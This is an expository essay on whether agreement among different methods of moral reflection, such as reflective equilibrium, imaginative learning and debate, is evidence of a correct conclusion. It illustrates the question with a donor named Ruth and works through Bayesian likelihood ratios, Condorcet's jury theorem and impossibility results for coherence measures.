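# Agreement between methods of moral reflection as a guide to correctness, and its limits

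## What it means for methods of moral reflection to agree

A scientist can check a doubtful measurement with another instrument, but someone who doubts a moral judgment has no instrument and usually thinks the question through again in a different way. She might test a principle against examples, find out more about the people her choice affects, or let an opponent attack her view. When these methods lead to the same conclusion, many people feel surer of it. A version of this idea appears in proposals for AI systems that would work out what people would value if they knew more and thought for longer.

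Whether that extra confidence is reasonable depends on what exactly agrees with what, and on what the agreement is supposed to be evidence of.

### What a reflection method is

A reflection method is a way of revising moral views, defined by the judgments a person starts from, the steps she may take, and the point at which she stops. The philosophers Baumberger and Brun describe the best-known method in these terms. A person begins with her judgments about some subject, introduces principles meant to account for them, and adjusts both until they fit each other. Philosophers call the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

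Changing any of the three parts gives a different method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the political philosopher John Rawls started only from *considered judgments*, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. David Lewis started from all of a person's opinions. These two starting points can lead to different conclusions even if every later step is the same. The stopping point matters as much. Rawls's ideal was to weigh every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but he doubted that anyone could do so. Anyone who follows him in practice therefore stops earlier and needs a rule for when to stop, because otherwise there is no final answer to compare.

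Lukas Gloor (2022), in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, instead divides what he calls a reflection procedure into two components. The *reflection environment* is the set of options available to a person, and the *reflection strategy* is how she uses them, including when she decides that she has finished. Gloor's own favourite environment is a quiet house by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser that answers questions and runs experiments in virtual reality. A person there could talk with simulated historical figures, or find out what a copy of her younger self would have come to value after reading the same books in another order. Gloor contrasts this with a much more rigid environment, a tree of yes-or-no questions written by the adviser, which leaves hardly any room for strategy.

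In the three-part definition, the environment limits which steps are possible, the strategy determines which steps the person takes and when she stops, and the starting judgments are those she brings with her. Two people with identical resources may therefore still be using different methods. Gloor places strategies on a spectrum. At the conservative end, a person guards certain convictions against change, and at the open-minded end, she tries to learn as much as she can without favouring any view. Nobody can stay fully open-minded to the end, because reaching an answer requires letting convictions form at some point. Much also depends on choices that look merely practical, such as whether to reflect alone or with others, and whom to include.

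### One question, three methods

Suppose Ruth has some money to give away each year and asks whether strangers abroad should count as much as people who live near her, leaving aside her friends and family. She starts out inclined to say no.

She begins by adjusting principles to cases. Her principle is that living nearby strengthens a person's claim to help. She would ruin her coat wading into the town pond to save a drowning child (the case is Peter Singer's), whether the child is local or a tourist's. That is consistent with her principle, because the tourist's child is nearby too. Then she imagines a family from overseas moving into the next street. She cannot believe that their claim on her grew when they arrived, so she gives up the principle. She keeps the judgment that she may favour her own children, and stops when her principles and judgments about giving fit together, with her answer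 now yes.

Some months later she sets the principles aside and tries another method. She starts from whatever she happens to care about and allows herself only to learn facts and picture them vividly. She reads about malaria wards and the price of bed nets, and spends several evenings imagining one mother waiting for a test result. She stops when another week of this no longer changes how she feels, and her answer is again yes.

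Finally, Ruth debates the question with two able critics. One is a political theorist who thinks that duties to help arise only among people who share institutions. The other is a local councillor who thinks that concern spread over everybody ends up reaching nobody. Ruth may answer them, concede a point or amend her view. She stops when neither has an objection she hasn't already addressed, and her answer is yes for the third time.

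If Ruth argues with the theorist on Monday and with the councillor on Tuesday, she uses one method twice, because the starting point, the permitted steps and the stopping rule are the same. If every conversation counted as a separate method, she could collect as many agreeing methods as she liked without learning anything new.

### Four things that go by the same name

The words "coherence" and "convergence" can refer to at least four different relations. They differ in what varies and in what has to match.

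| Relation | What varies | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | Nothing; there is one person with one view | The beliefs in that view, which must be consistent and support each other |
| Agreement across methods | The method, for the same person and question | The conclusion |
| Agreement across runs | The order of steps and the accidents along the way, within one method | The conclusion |
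| Agreement among people | The person who reflects | The conclusion |

Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose Ruth's work on cases had gone the other way, and she now agrees with the theorist that duties to help come from shared institutions, so that the family from overseas gained its claim to help only when it began paying local taxes. Her view is internally consistent. But a month of reading about malaria might still have led her to answer yes, as might considering the same cases in a different order. Her brother may also hold the opposite view just as consistently.

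In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) studied this gap between the individual and the group with a formal model of a community. They guaranteed that every agent would reach an equilibrium of its own and placed numerous constraints on how the agents deliberated. Even so, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. The model shows that people can each put their own beliefs in order without coming to agree, though this result does not come from observing real people.

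In the original story, Ruth has agreement across methods, since she got the same answer three times. But she has never examined her belief that her government should put its own citizens first because they matter more, which contradicts her new conclusion. A more thorough adjustment of principles to cases would have exposed the conflict, but hers covered only private giving. She also used each method just once, and for all she knows, she would have reached the opposite conclusion if the councillor had spoken before the theorist. Her brother could try the same three methods and answer no each time.

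Agreement across runs is harder to observe, because nobody can forget a month of reading and start afresh. In Gloor's house by the lake, Ruth could send twenty copies of herself through the facts about malaria in twenty different orders. Gloor remarks that different outcomes from different runs suggest that something about the way of reflecting is unreliable, so different answers from the copies would count against the method. Philosophers call this sensitivity to order and accident "path dependence". Twenty yeses would remove that worry, but the method could still be consistently wrong. Arguing with critics might still have led Ruth to no, her belief about governments would still contradict her answer, and her brother's twenty copies might all say no.

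As for agreement among people, suppose everyone in Ruth's street watches the same film about a famine and says yes the next morning. Few of them could reconcile that answer with their other beliefs. Many would give it up if someone argued against it, or would never have reached it if they had seen the film a month later, just after a flood in their own town.

### Agreeing on a verdict and agreeing on the reasons

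Ruth's three yeses also rest on different grounds. She concluded from working through cases that distance has no moral weight. Her evenings of imagining gave her a strong sense of how much the people in those wards need help. She learned from the arguments only that two defences of partiality fail, and a better one may exist.

The difference is easy to miss because all three support the same donation. If a given sum does twenty times as much good abroad as at home, someone who gives her neighbours twice the weight of strangers will still send the money abroad, since 1 × 20 is more than 2 × 1. A vivid grasp of the need overseas may therefore have shown Ruth where her money does most good without settling whether strangers *count* as much as neighbours. These are separate questions, so an answer to one should not be counted as further support for an answer to the other.

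The reasons behind a verdict also affect whether it changes when circumstances do. If the need abroad shrinks until the same sum does only one and a half times as much good there as at home, the person who gives neighbours double weight will keep her money at home (1 × 1.5 is less than 2 × 1), while the person who gives distance no weight will still send it abroad. They had agreed on what to do under the original conditions, but on little else. So to tell whether methods agree, we need to state their conclusions precisely enough to see whether they are the same.

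### The agreement heuristic

The agreement heuristic is a rule about confidence: *when different reflection methods lead to the same moral conclusion, be more confident in that conclusion than you would be if only one of them had led to it.* In terms of probability, let C be the claim that the conclusion is correct, A the finding that one method leads to it, and B the finding that another does. The heuristic is then the inequality

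P(C | A and B) > P(C | A),

where the bar means "given that".

The inequality does not specify how large the increase is or guarantee that the conclusion is then more likely right than wrong. It is also a rule of thumb, which can fail where the two methods are prone to the same mistake. People who take comfort in agreement may overlook that the inequality also makes disagreement count against the conclusion. P(C | A) is an average of P(C | A and B) and P(C | A and not B), weighted by how likely B and not B are, given A. If agreement would raise Ruth's confidence above that average, disagreement would have to lower it. She therefore cannot dismiss a single no as noise if she counts three yeses as support. And if she was certain beforehand that her evenings of imagining would end in yes, that result gives her no further evidence.

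What "correct" means in the definition depends on whether moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. If it is right, whether strangers abroad count as much as Ruth's neighbours does not depend on what she or anybody else concludes, and agreement is evidence about that fact. Moral anti-realists deny that there are such truths, but they can still make sense of error, because Ruth may be wrong about her idealized values, meaning what she would value after some specified improvement in her knowledge and thinking. Agreement is then evidence about those values. Gloor, an anti-realist, adds that any naturalist realism with practical consequences predicts that philosophically sophisticated reasoners would end up believing the same things after ideal reflection. A realist could reject Gloor's account of what realism involves by holding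 that even excellent reasoners might go on missing the truth.

### Two stronger claims

Treating agreement as evidence that a conclusion is correct differs from holding that agreement *makes* it correct. If agreement is only evidence, Ruth's three methods could all have led her wrong, just as three honest witnesses can all misidentify a man in bad light. If agreement makes a conclusion correct, it makes no sense to ask whether methods that agree have all led her wrong. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws the corresponding distinction for reflective equilibrium, which its advocates present as an account of when a belief is justified, not of what makes it true.

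The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that moral inquiry looks unconstrained if, as some anti-realists say, its end point constitutes the moral truth. If the inquiry veered towards maximizing the number of bricks and kept going that way, maximizing bricks would become right as a result. Carlsmith has a single inquiry in mind. Requiring several inquiries to agree narrows the possible results but does not fully answer his objection, since they could all veer in the same direction.

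Another way to strengthen the heuristic is to make agreement the *aim* of reflection, but agreement is easy to produce. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post about processes that an AI system might use to settle on values, gives the example of reconciling a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, but it becomes much easier if the process drops one of them at any point. Similarly, Ruth could stop caring about her neighbours, and her principles, sympathies and arguments would then agree easily. Or she could invite only critics who already think as she does. If agreement were the aim, both would be progress. Some would go further and call agreement at best an easily observed proxy for what a person wants from reflection, which is a mind improved in the right way. The heuristic gives Ruth no reason to take either shortcut,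 just as a patient who wants a second opinion has no reason to tell the second doctor what to find.

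## Coherence within a single moral view

Moral philosophers use Ruth's first method, adjusting principles to cases, more than any other, and some think it is the only defensible one. If fitting together is enough to justify a person's moral beliefs, a second method has little to add. Otherwise, we need to know what else justification requires and whether another method could supply it.

### How the method works

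The idea began in logic in the 1950s, when the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that we drop a rule when it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and drop an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Someone might believe that if rain makes the street wet, a wet street shows that it has rained, then give up that rule when she sees a neighbour hosing down his car. A gambler who feels sure that red is due after ten blacks may instead give up the inference, because he won't abandon what he knows about roulette wheels. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) note in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, that Goodman admitted the procedure was circular but considered the circle virtuous.

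Rawls applied the procedure to justice in 1971 and added a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. He then asked whether the principles they would choose match our firmest convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust. If they do not, we may change either the description of the imagined choice or the conviction, since even our firmest convictions are fixed only provisionally.

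The device is optional, and the procedure that remains without it starts by selecting judgments. Rawls counts only judgments made when the person is informed, calm and has no stake in the answer. He also excludes judgments made with hesitation, which some critics reject. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), imagines two principles that each give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone leans weakly towards the first principle's verdict in nine cases and is certain of the second's in the other. If she discards her weak judgments, the second principle wins, although the first does better in nine cases out of ten. Knight would include hesitant judgments and decide their weight through reflection.

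Next, Ruth looks for principles that account for her judgments. Cath (2016), in another handbook chapter called *Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that a principle has to account for what a person judges, not for the fact that she judges it. For example, a moral principle should explain why Ruth must save a drowning child, while her upbringing may explain why she *thinks* she must.

Suppose Ruth, having given up her principle about distance, now holds that a person must save a life when she can do so without giving up much. She still thinks that she may throw away a letter asking her to pay for one sick child's medicine, but that she may not walk past the child in the pond. Under her principle, both are wrong, so she looks for a difference between them. Perhaps it matters that thousands of other people received the letter, but when she imagines a dozen bystanders round the pond doing nothing,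 she still thinks she has to wade in. She can find no other difference that seems to matter, and she was never very sure about the letter. She therefore revises her view by keeping the principle and giving up her judgment that she may throw the letter away.

Encouraged, Ruth tries a bolder principle, that people should always do whatever saves the most lives. This would require a surgeon to kill an unwilling patient whose organs would save five others. Ruth is far more certain that the surgeon must not do this than she is of her new principle, so this time she gives up the principle and replaces it with a narrower one about what people should do with their own money and time.

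In both conflicts she kept whatever she was more confident of. Many accounts of the method recommend this, but Cath remarks that the method's advocates say less than one might like about which side to revise.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

If Ruth stops here, she has reached *narrow* reflective equilibrium. Her principles match her initial judgments on the subject, after some fairly minor revisions. To reach *wide* reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and make the result fit her background theories, which are her other beliefs that bear on the question, such as beliefs about psychology, economics or metaphysics.

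A background theory can cast doubt on a moral view even when no particular case does. Rawls assumed that persons are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought this separation was less deep. On his view, making one person bear a burden for another's benefit is rather like making someone bear a burden now for a benefit she will enjoy later. If Parfit persuades Ruth, she has a new reason to doubt her verdict on the surgeon. She might instead keep the verdict and conclude from it that Parfit is wrong.

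Most advocates of reflective equilibrium defend only the wide version. Narrow equilibrium makes a person's existing opinions coherent, and few philosophers think that coherence alone could justify them.

### The claim that coherence justifies

The case for treating wide equilibrium as a source of justification can be put as a short argument about Ruth.

1. Her moral judgments, principles and background beliefs support each other, and she knows that they do.
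2. Beliefs that support each other in this way are justified.
3. A justified moral belief is more likely to be true than an unjustified one.
4. So her moral beliefs are more likely to be true than they would be if they did not fit together.

The first premise is hard to make precise. Mutual support has to be more than consistency, since unrelated opinions can be consistent. One proposal is that each belief should make the others more probable. But many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, in which case their probability is already 1 and nothing can raise it. The usual alternative is that the beliefs explain or provide premises for one another.

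Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, sets a stricter standard for moral theories. The principles must be consistent, a path of justification must connect each of them to all the others, and the theory must answer every moral question it counts as legitimate. Utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much good as possible, passes easily because it has a single principle that answers every moral question. But a theory could pass even if nobody found any of its verdicts attractive. Sayre-McCord expects our moral intuitions to favour principles that conflict, and argues that coherence in a theory people actually use is overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. That is a minority opinion, but a very tidy view may indeed be tidy because it leaves out whatever was hard to reconcile.

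Most of the dispute is about the second premise. False beliefs can explain and support each other just as well as true ones, so their coherence seems to show nothing about whether they are true. Some philosophers reply that a coherent set of moral beliefs is what *makes* moral claims true. A problem with this view is that torture might be wrong for one person and permissible for another whose beliefs are equally coherent. Others reply that Ruth is justified from her own point of view, because her other beliefs give her a reason to hold each one.

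This second reply defends premise 2 but undermines premise 3. Suppose an employer thinks one candidate is better than another because of a prejudice, and also believes that he isn't prejudiced. The two beliefs fit together. Perhaps he is justified from his own point of view, but that doesn't make his choice of candidate more likely to be right. The argument needs "justified" to mean both "reasonable from the person's own point of view" and "likely to be true". Probability theorists have similarly concluded that agreement among beliefs gives them no support unless there is some independent reason to trust them.

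Defenders of the method often add that no moral belief is fully justified until it coheres with the rest. Kauppinen and Hirvelä doubt this too, because someone can know that it is wrong to bomb civilians who threaten nobody even if she also accepts a misguided theory that permits it.

### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt made the best-known version of the complaint in 1979. He thought that being firmly held does not give a moral conviction any better standing than a fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. Peter Singer had already suggested that such convictions might come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive. Later critics have added evolution and the results of psychological experiments to his list. They argue that if a person's conclusions depend on her starting points, and those have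 nothing to do with moral truth, then her conclusions are not justified, however carefully she has fitted them together.

Advocates of wide equilibrium answer that the method already allows for this criticism. A critic who dismisses a judgment because it comes from disgust relies on another judgment, that disgust is no guide to right and wrong. She is weighing moral beliefs against a background theory, as the method recommends. But this answer only helps people who know what has influenced them. Someone who has never suspected that disgust lies behind her views on sex may reach equilibrium with those views unchanged.

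In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone, whom Cath names Bill, whose considered judgments include the extreme view that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He is confident of it, knows all the non-moral facts and has nothing to gain. He might follow the method faultlessly and still believe it at the end. Kelly and McGrath think Bill's belief would obviously be unreasonable, so reaching equilibrium cannot be enough to make a belief reasonable. In their view, philosophers miss the problem because they choose examples from judgments that they and their readers share. We accept "slavery is wrong" as a good starting point because we know that it is true, and then attribute our confidence to the method.

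Cath replies that if Bill is like us in every other respect, his belief about killing will clash with almost everything else he thinks, and he will soon give it up. For the belief to survive, he must have many other perverse beliefs, or be much surer of this one than of anything else. But it is less clear that someone with those beliefs is unreasonable rather than just badly wrong.

The reply makes the case less damaging, since a single bad judgment is unlikely to corrupt a whole view. But it leaves open the possibility that Ruth is wrong about what matters most to her, whether strangers abroad count as much as her neighbours. It is little comfort that she may be wrong in a reasonable way. Her risk is also more ordinary than Bill's. A whole set of mildly prejudiced judgments from the same upbringing would support one another, so no conflict among them would reveal the prejudice.

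### Where the credibility comes from

Many defenders now accept part of Brandt's complaint. They hold that considered judgments need some credibility of their own before reflection starts, and that coherence then adds to it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä consider this the best formulation of the method. Baumberger and Brun similarly require that enough of the commitments a person holds at the end of reflection have some credibility that does not come from their coherence.

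The source of that credibility is harder to identify. Knight argues that we cannot rule out theories of ethics on which removing distortions from our judgments brings us closer to the truth, so the fact that someone holds a considered judgment is at least weak evidence for it. But if holding a judgment under good conditions is enough to give it credibility, Bill's judgment about killing has some too.

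Kelly and McGrath would keep Bill's judgment out by letting people start only from beliefs they are already justified in holding, though even they wonder whether the result would still count as reflective equilibrium. Many defenders of the method object that we are supposed to find out by reflecting which beliefs are justified, not settle it beforehand. Kauppinen and Hirvelä prefer a compromise in which a judgment counts as considered only if the person formed it in a way that is *in fact* generally reliable, whatever she thinks of its reliability and whatever the judgment's content. Coherence would then build on reliably formed judgments. But Ruth could fail this test without being able to tell, and so believe she is in equilibrium when she is not.

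Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, required background theories to favour a principle on grounds that are to some degree independent of the judgments the principle already fits. Suppose Ruth defends her verdict on the surgeon by saying that persons are separate, but her only reason for believing this is that otherwise the surgeon would be right to kill. Her theory of persons adds no support, because it rests entirely on that verdict. If she instead believes that persons are separate because of how memory and experience work, that belief can give her principle new support.

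D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy this rule artificially, by holding back a few judgments and bringing them in later as support for a background theory. Knight answers that the rule forbids this, because a judgment that already supports the principle may not be counted a second time. He seems right, but preventing double counting does not show that the evidence is good. Bill's theory of human nature may rest on judgments that are separate from his judgment about killing and just as perverse.

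The most modest defence gives up the claim that equilibrium guarantees justification. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls the method the only defensible one, but he says we can accept that someone conscientiously sought equilibrium without concluding that he is justified in believing what he found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this remark to answer the charge of relativism, but it applies equally to Bill.

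Kauppinen and Hirvelä compare two women who both hold Bill's belief. Anna has tested it against principles, arguments and everything else she thinks, while Bella has always believed it. Neither is justified, but Anna has inquired well, and it is hard to say what more she could have done. On this view, reflective equilibrium is a method of inquiry that mainly produces understanding. If Ruth has carried it through, she can explain why the surgeon must not kill his patient, say whether it would make a difference if the patient had volunteered, and defend her view to other people.

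Singer would say that Anna could instead have set aside all her judgments about cases and looked for self-evident moral axioms. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this is even more likely to end in abhorrent views, because nothing from common sense holds the inquirer back. Whether or not they are right, neither procedure protects a person whose starting points are bad. A second method might, but only if it didn't begin from the same judgments.

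### A family of 256

Advocates of the method disagree about nearly every part of it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reduce these disagreements to eight binary choices.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Who reflects | An individual | A group |
| Type of starting judgment | Considered judgments | Intuitions |
| Level of starting judgments | Particular cases | Any level of generality |
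| What competes to account for them | Single principles | Whole theories |
| Further inputs | None (narrow) | Arguments from background theories (wide) |
| What to filter out | Judgments the person thinks unreliable | Judgments that are in fact unreliable |
| How to adjust | Belief by belief, guided by confidence | By comparing the plausibility of whole packages |
| Source of justification | Coherence alone | Coherence among inputs credible on their own |

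Eight such choices give 2⁸, or 256, variants. Each variant can have any of four aims (justifying beliefs, giving a moral justification, describing what people think, and inquiring responsibly), which brings the total to 1,024.

Not all of the 256 combinations count as different reflection methods. The last choice concerns why the result is justified. Two people who differ only on that choice could go through identical steps and reach the same conclusion, so their agreement would not be evidence that the conclusion is correct. Leaving out that choice reduces the number to 128. The two ways of filtering are also the same for anyone who is right about what distorts her judgment.

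Other choices can change the answer. The chapter's example is Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should mostly leave people's economic choices alone, and that it should tax people to provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. One principle she considers is to maximise total well-being. It fits her determinism and her belief about taxation, but she would have to give up her beliefs about reward and economic freedom. The other is to give everyone fair access to social advantages, under rules that do most for the worst off. It fits most of her moral beliefs but fits poorly with her determinism, and she would have to settle for taxes that pay for education and healthcare.

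Oona chooses the second principle because she trusts her moral beliefs more than her metaphysics. She amends it so that people keep what they are entitled to instead of what they deserve, which eases the conflict with determinism. But the first principle would also have given her a coherent view. If she had compared the two views as wholes, she might have found the first more plausible and dropped her beliefs about reward and freedom. If she had looked for a narrow equilibrium, her determinism would never have come up, and she would have settled on the second principle more easily.

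A philosopher who reports that a principle "survives reflective equilibrium" has therefore usually tried only one member of the family. The others might give different answers, even though they share a name. Some agreement would also be unsurprising, because each of the 256 variants differs from eight others in a single choice, and many of these pairs would start Oona off with exactly the same beliefs.

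## How far agreement should raise confidence

Two variants of reflective equilibrium that differ in a single choice will often give the same answer, and Ruth learns little when they do. She should learn more when methods with less in common agree. Probability theory lets us work out how much more, and philosophers usually start with the example of witnesses in court.

### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who independently tell the same story. Any one report does little to confirm the story, which may be improbable to begin with, but Lewis thought that matching reports make it highly probable. A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several of them would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Lewis compared this to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several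 times in a row.

As Olsson explained in *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005), Lewis had memory in mind as well as courts. An apparent memory from the age of five may have little credibility by itself, but if enough such memories fit together, they probably record something that happened. We can treat Ruth's three methods in the same way, as evidence about whether strangers abroad count as much as her neighbours.

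### A question with two answers

Suppose each of Ruth's methods has the same reliability *r*, the probability that it gives the correct answer. A method then gives yes with probability *r* if yes is correct, and with probability 1 − *r* if no is correct. A yes is therefore *r*/(1 − *r*) times as likely if yes is correct as it is if no is correct. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

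Now suppose that *k* methods all give yes. If they are independent, then once we fix the correct answer, we can multiply their separate probabilities:

P(*k* yeses | yes is correct) / P(*k* yeses | no is correct) = *r*ᵏ / (1 − *r*)ᵏ = (*r*/(1 − *r*))ᵏ

Ruth then uses Bayes' theorem to update her confidence. She starts with her prior odds on yes, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds.

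Suppose her confidence starts at 0.5, which is odds of 1, and *r* is 0.7. One yes multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and raises her confidence to 0.70. Three yeses multiply her odds by 2.33³, or about 12.7, and raise her confidence to 12.7/13.7, or about 0.93. Other values of *r* give very different results.

| Reliability of each method | One yes | Two yeses | Three yeses | Five yeses |
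|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The starting probability matters too. Ruth was at first inclined to say no, so perhaps she should start at 0.3. The first yes then raises her probability to only 0.5, and all three raise it to 0.84. For Bill's belief that people must sometimes kill at random, we might start at one in a thousand. Three methods with a reliability of 0.7 would raise that to little more than one in a hundred, and it would take nine to make the belief more likely true than false.

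A no lowers the odds by the same factor that a yes raises them. If two of Ruth's methods had given yes and the third no, her confidence would be 0.70, the same as after a single yes.

### A possible shared source

The figure of 0.93 assumes that Ruth is certain her methods are independent. Suppose instead that she sees a 0.5 chance that all three merely repeat one shared influence, such as her upbringing, and that this influence has a reliability of 0.7 itself. If yes is correct, the probability of three yeses is

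0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ = 0.5215,

and if no is correct, it is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.1635.

The likelihood ratio is now only about 3.2, which takes her from 0.5 to about 0.76.

Ruth's confidence should be less than halfway between 0.70 and 0.93, because the agreement is itself evidence of a shared influence. Methods that repeat the same influence always agree, whereas three independent methods, each with a reliability of 0.7, agree only 37% of the time. After three yeses, Ruth should therefore raise the probability of a shared influence from 0.5 to about 0.73.

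More agreement can lower her confidence. If she has the same doubt about a shared influence, her confidence is 0.74 after five yeses and 0.71 after ten. Ten independent methods of this quality would almost never all agree, so after ten yeses she can be nearly sure that all the answers came from one source.

### Methods that do worse than chance

If *r* is 0.4, each yes multiplies Ruth's odds by two thirds, so three independent yeses lower her confidence from 0.5 to about 0.23. She would do better to believe the opposite of the answers her methods give. Her methods could be this bad without her noticing, for instance if they all depend on sympathies that reliably favour the wrong people.

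The French mathematician Condorcet applied the same reasoning to voters in 1785. In what we now call his jury theorem, voters choose between two options, and each independently has the same probability *r* of choosing correctly. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 if *r* is above 0.5 and falls towards 0 if *r* is below 0.5. When *r* is 0.7, the probability is 0.78 with three voters and 0.92 with eleven. When *r* is 0.4, it is 0.35 with three voters and 0.25 with eleven.

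The figure for three voters at 0.7 is lower than the 0.93 Ruth reached with three methods because Condorcet asked how likely the majority is to be right before anyone counts the votes. Once the votes are counted, a unanimous result justifies a confidence of 0.93, while a two-to-one split justifies only 0.70. The average of these, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.78.

Once we know the votes, only the margin matters. A vote of six to five is worth no more than one person's opinion, since five of the yeses cancel the five noes. Ruth has far fewer methods than an electorate has voters, so the number of methods can't make up for a low *r*.

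### More than two answers

Lewis's false witnesses could have told many different stories, but Ruth's question has only one wrong answer, so any two methods that get it wrong will agree.

She could ask a finer question, such as *how much* strangers count, on a scale with ten steps. Suppose she finds all ten answers equally likely beforehand. Two independent methods each have a reliability of 0.4, and when one of them errs, it is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers. The probability that it gives a particular wrong answer is then 0.6/9, or about 0.067. If both methods give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

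0.4² / (0.4² + 9 × (0.6/9)²) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8.

With only two possible answers, the answer the same two methods agree on has a probability of just 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, of being correct. Each method is wrong more often than right in both cases. But guessing among ten answers would succeed only one time in ten, so a reliability of 0.4 is four times as good as chance, and two mistaken methods rarely give the same wrong answer. *r* therefore has to exceed one divided by the number of answers, which is 0.5 only when there are two.

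Much depends on whether mistakes scatter across the wrong answers. Suppose that one of the ten answers is especially tempting, perhaps because Ruth grew up with it, and that any method that errs gives this answer unless it is the correct one. If two methods with a reliability of 0.4 agree on the tempting answer, its probability *falls* from 0.1 to about 0.05. If they agree on one of the others, its probability rises to about 0.97 (assuming that mistakes scatter evenly when the tempting answer is correct). The methods are still independent in the sense defined earlier, because once we know the correct answer, a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other any more likely. So Ruth can't make agreement stronger evidence just by dividing "no" into nine shades. She also needs some reason to think that methods that err would give different shades.

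### Witnesses who know nothing

Lewis insisted that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, who then held that coherence alone can justify beliefs, replied in 1985 that Lewis had misread his own example. BonJour argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report carries any weight.

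The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* includes a proof that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions. Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the story is true, one report doesn't change the probability that the other witness will tell the same story. A report has no credibility of its own if it doesn't change the probability that the story is true. If two reports are independent and neither has any credibility of its own, the two together don't change that probability either. When there are two possible answers, the formula shows this directly. A worthless method has an *r* of 0.5, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying any number of these ratios together still gives 1.

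Suppose five witnesses each pick one of ten suspects by rolling a ten-sided die, and all five name Smith. The chance of this is one in 100,000 whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so their agreement is no evidence against him. BonJour's claim is still tempting because in real life we would stop believing that the witnesses had rolled dice, and would suspect that they had seen something or had agreed on a name beforehand. But anyone who concludes that they saw something must already have thought it possible that their reports were worth more than a roll of a die, which is the credibility that Lewis required.

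Michael Huemer published an early version of the proof in 1997 and later came to doubt its definitions. He now prefers a weaker definition of a report with no credibility of its own, which requires only that the report leave the probability unchanged when the second witness fails to back it up. He also proposes a looser definition of independence. Reports that meet both conditions can still raise the probability of the story when they agree. This does not seem to help BonJour much, because Ruth's methods meet the conditions too. With *r* at 0.7, a yes from one method and a no from another leave her at 0.5, where she began. Yet a yes from either method alone would have brought her to 0.70, and BonJour's claim was surprising because it was about reports that are worthless on their own.

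The result favours those defenders of reflective equilibrium who say that considered judgments need some credibility before coherence can add to it. If the reports are independent and each has some credibility, their agreement always supports the story more than either report does alone. If the reports are not independent, their agreement may not add support. For example, one anonymous letter accusing Smith may raise our suspicions of him, but two letters with identical wording may suggest that somebody is trying to frame him.

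### Conclusions that fit together without matching

So far Ruth has answered yes by all three methods, but her answers rest on different claims, about distance, need and the arguments for partiality. These claims fit together well. If we could measure how well, and if a set of claims that fit together better was always more likely to be true, she could compare whole sets of conclusions without needing them to match exactly.

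Philosophers have proposed several such measures. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both say that Steve did it, the measure gives 1. If one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James", it gives only 0.2, because they overlap on one suspect out of five. Tomoji Shogenji's measure instead divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims had no bearing on each other. It gives a higher score to agreement on something specific. Two witnesses who both accuse Steve get 5, whereas two who both say "Steve, Martin or David" get about 1.7.

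Two impossibility results suggest that no such measure can do what Ruth wants. Both concern independent sources that each have some credibility, and both assume that coherence depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations are, not on who makes them. They compare equally reliable sources because a more reliable source makes its claims more probable however badly they fit together.

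In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) give a short version of the first result, which they originally published in 2003. They compare two sets of three claims. Before anyone reports the claims, the probability that all three are true is 0.05 in both sets, but the remaining probability is spread differently.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
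| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, after reports from good sources | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All true, after reports from poor sources | 0.17 | 0.15 |

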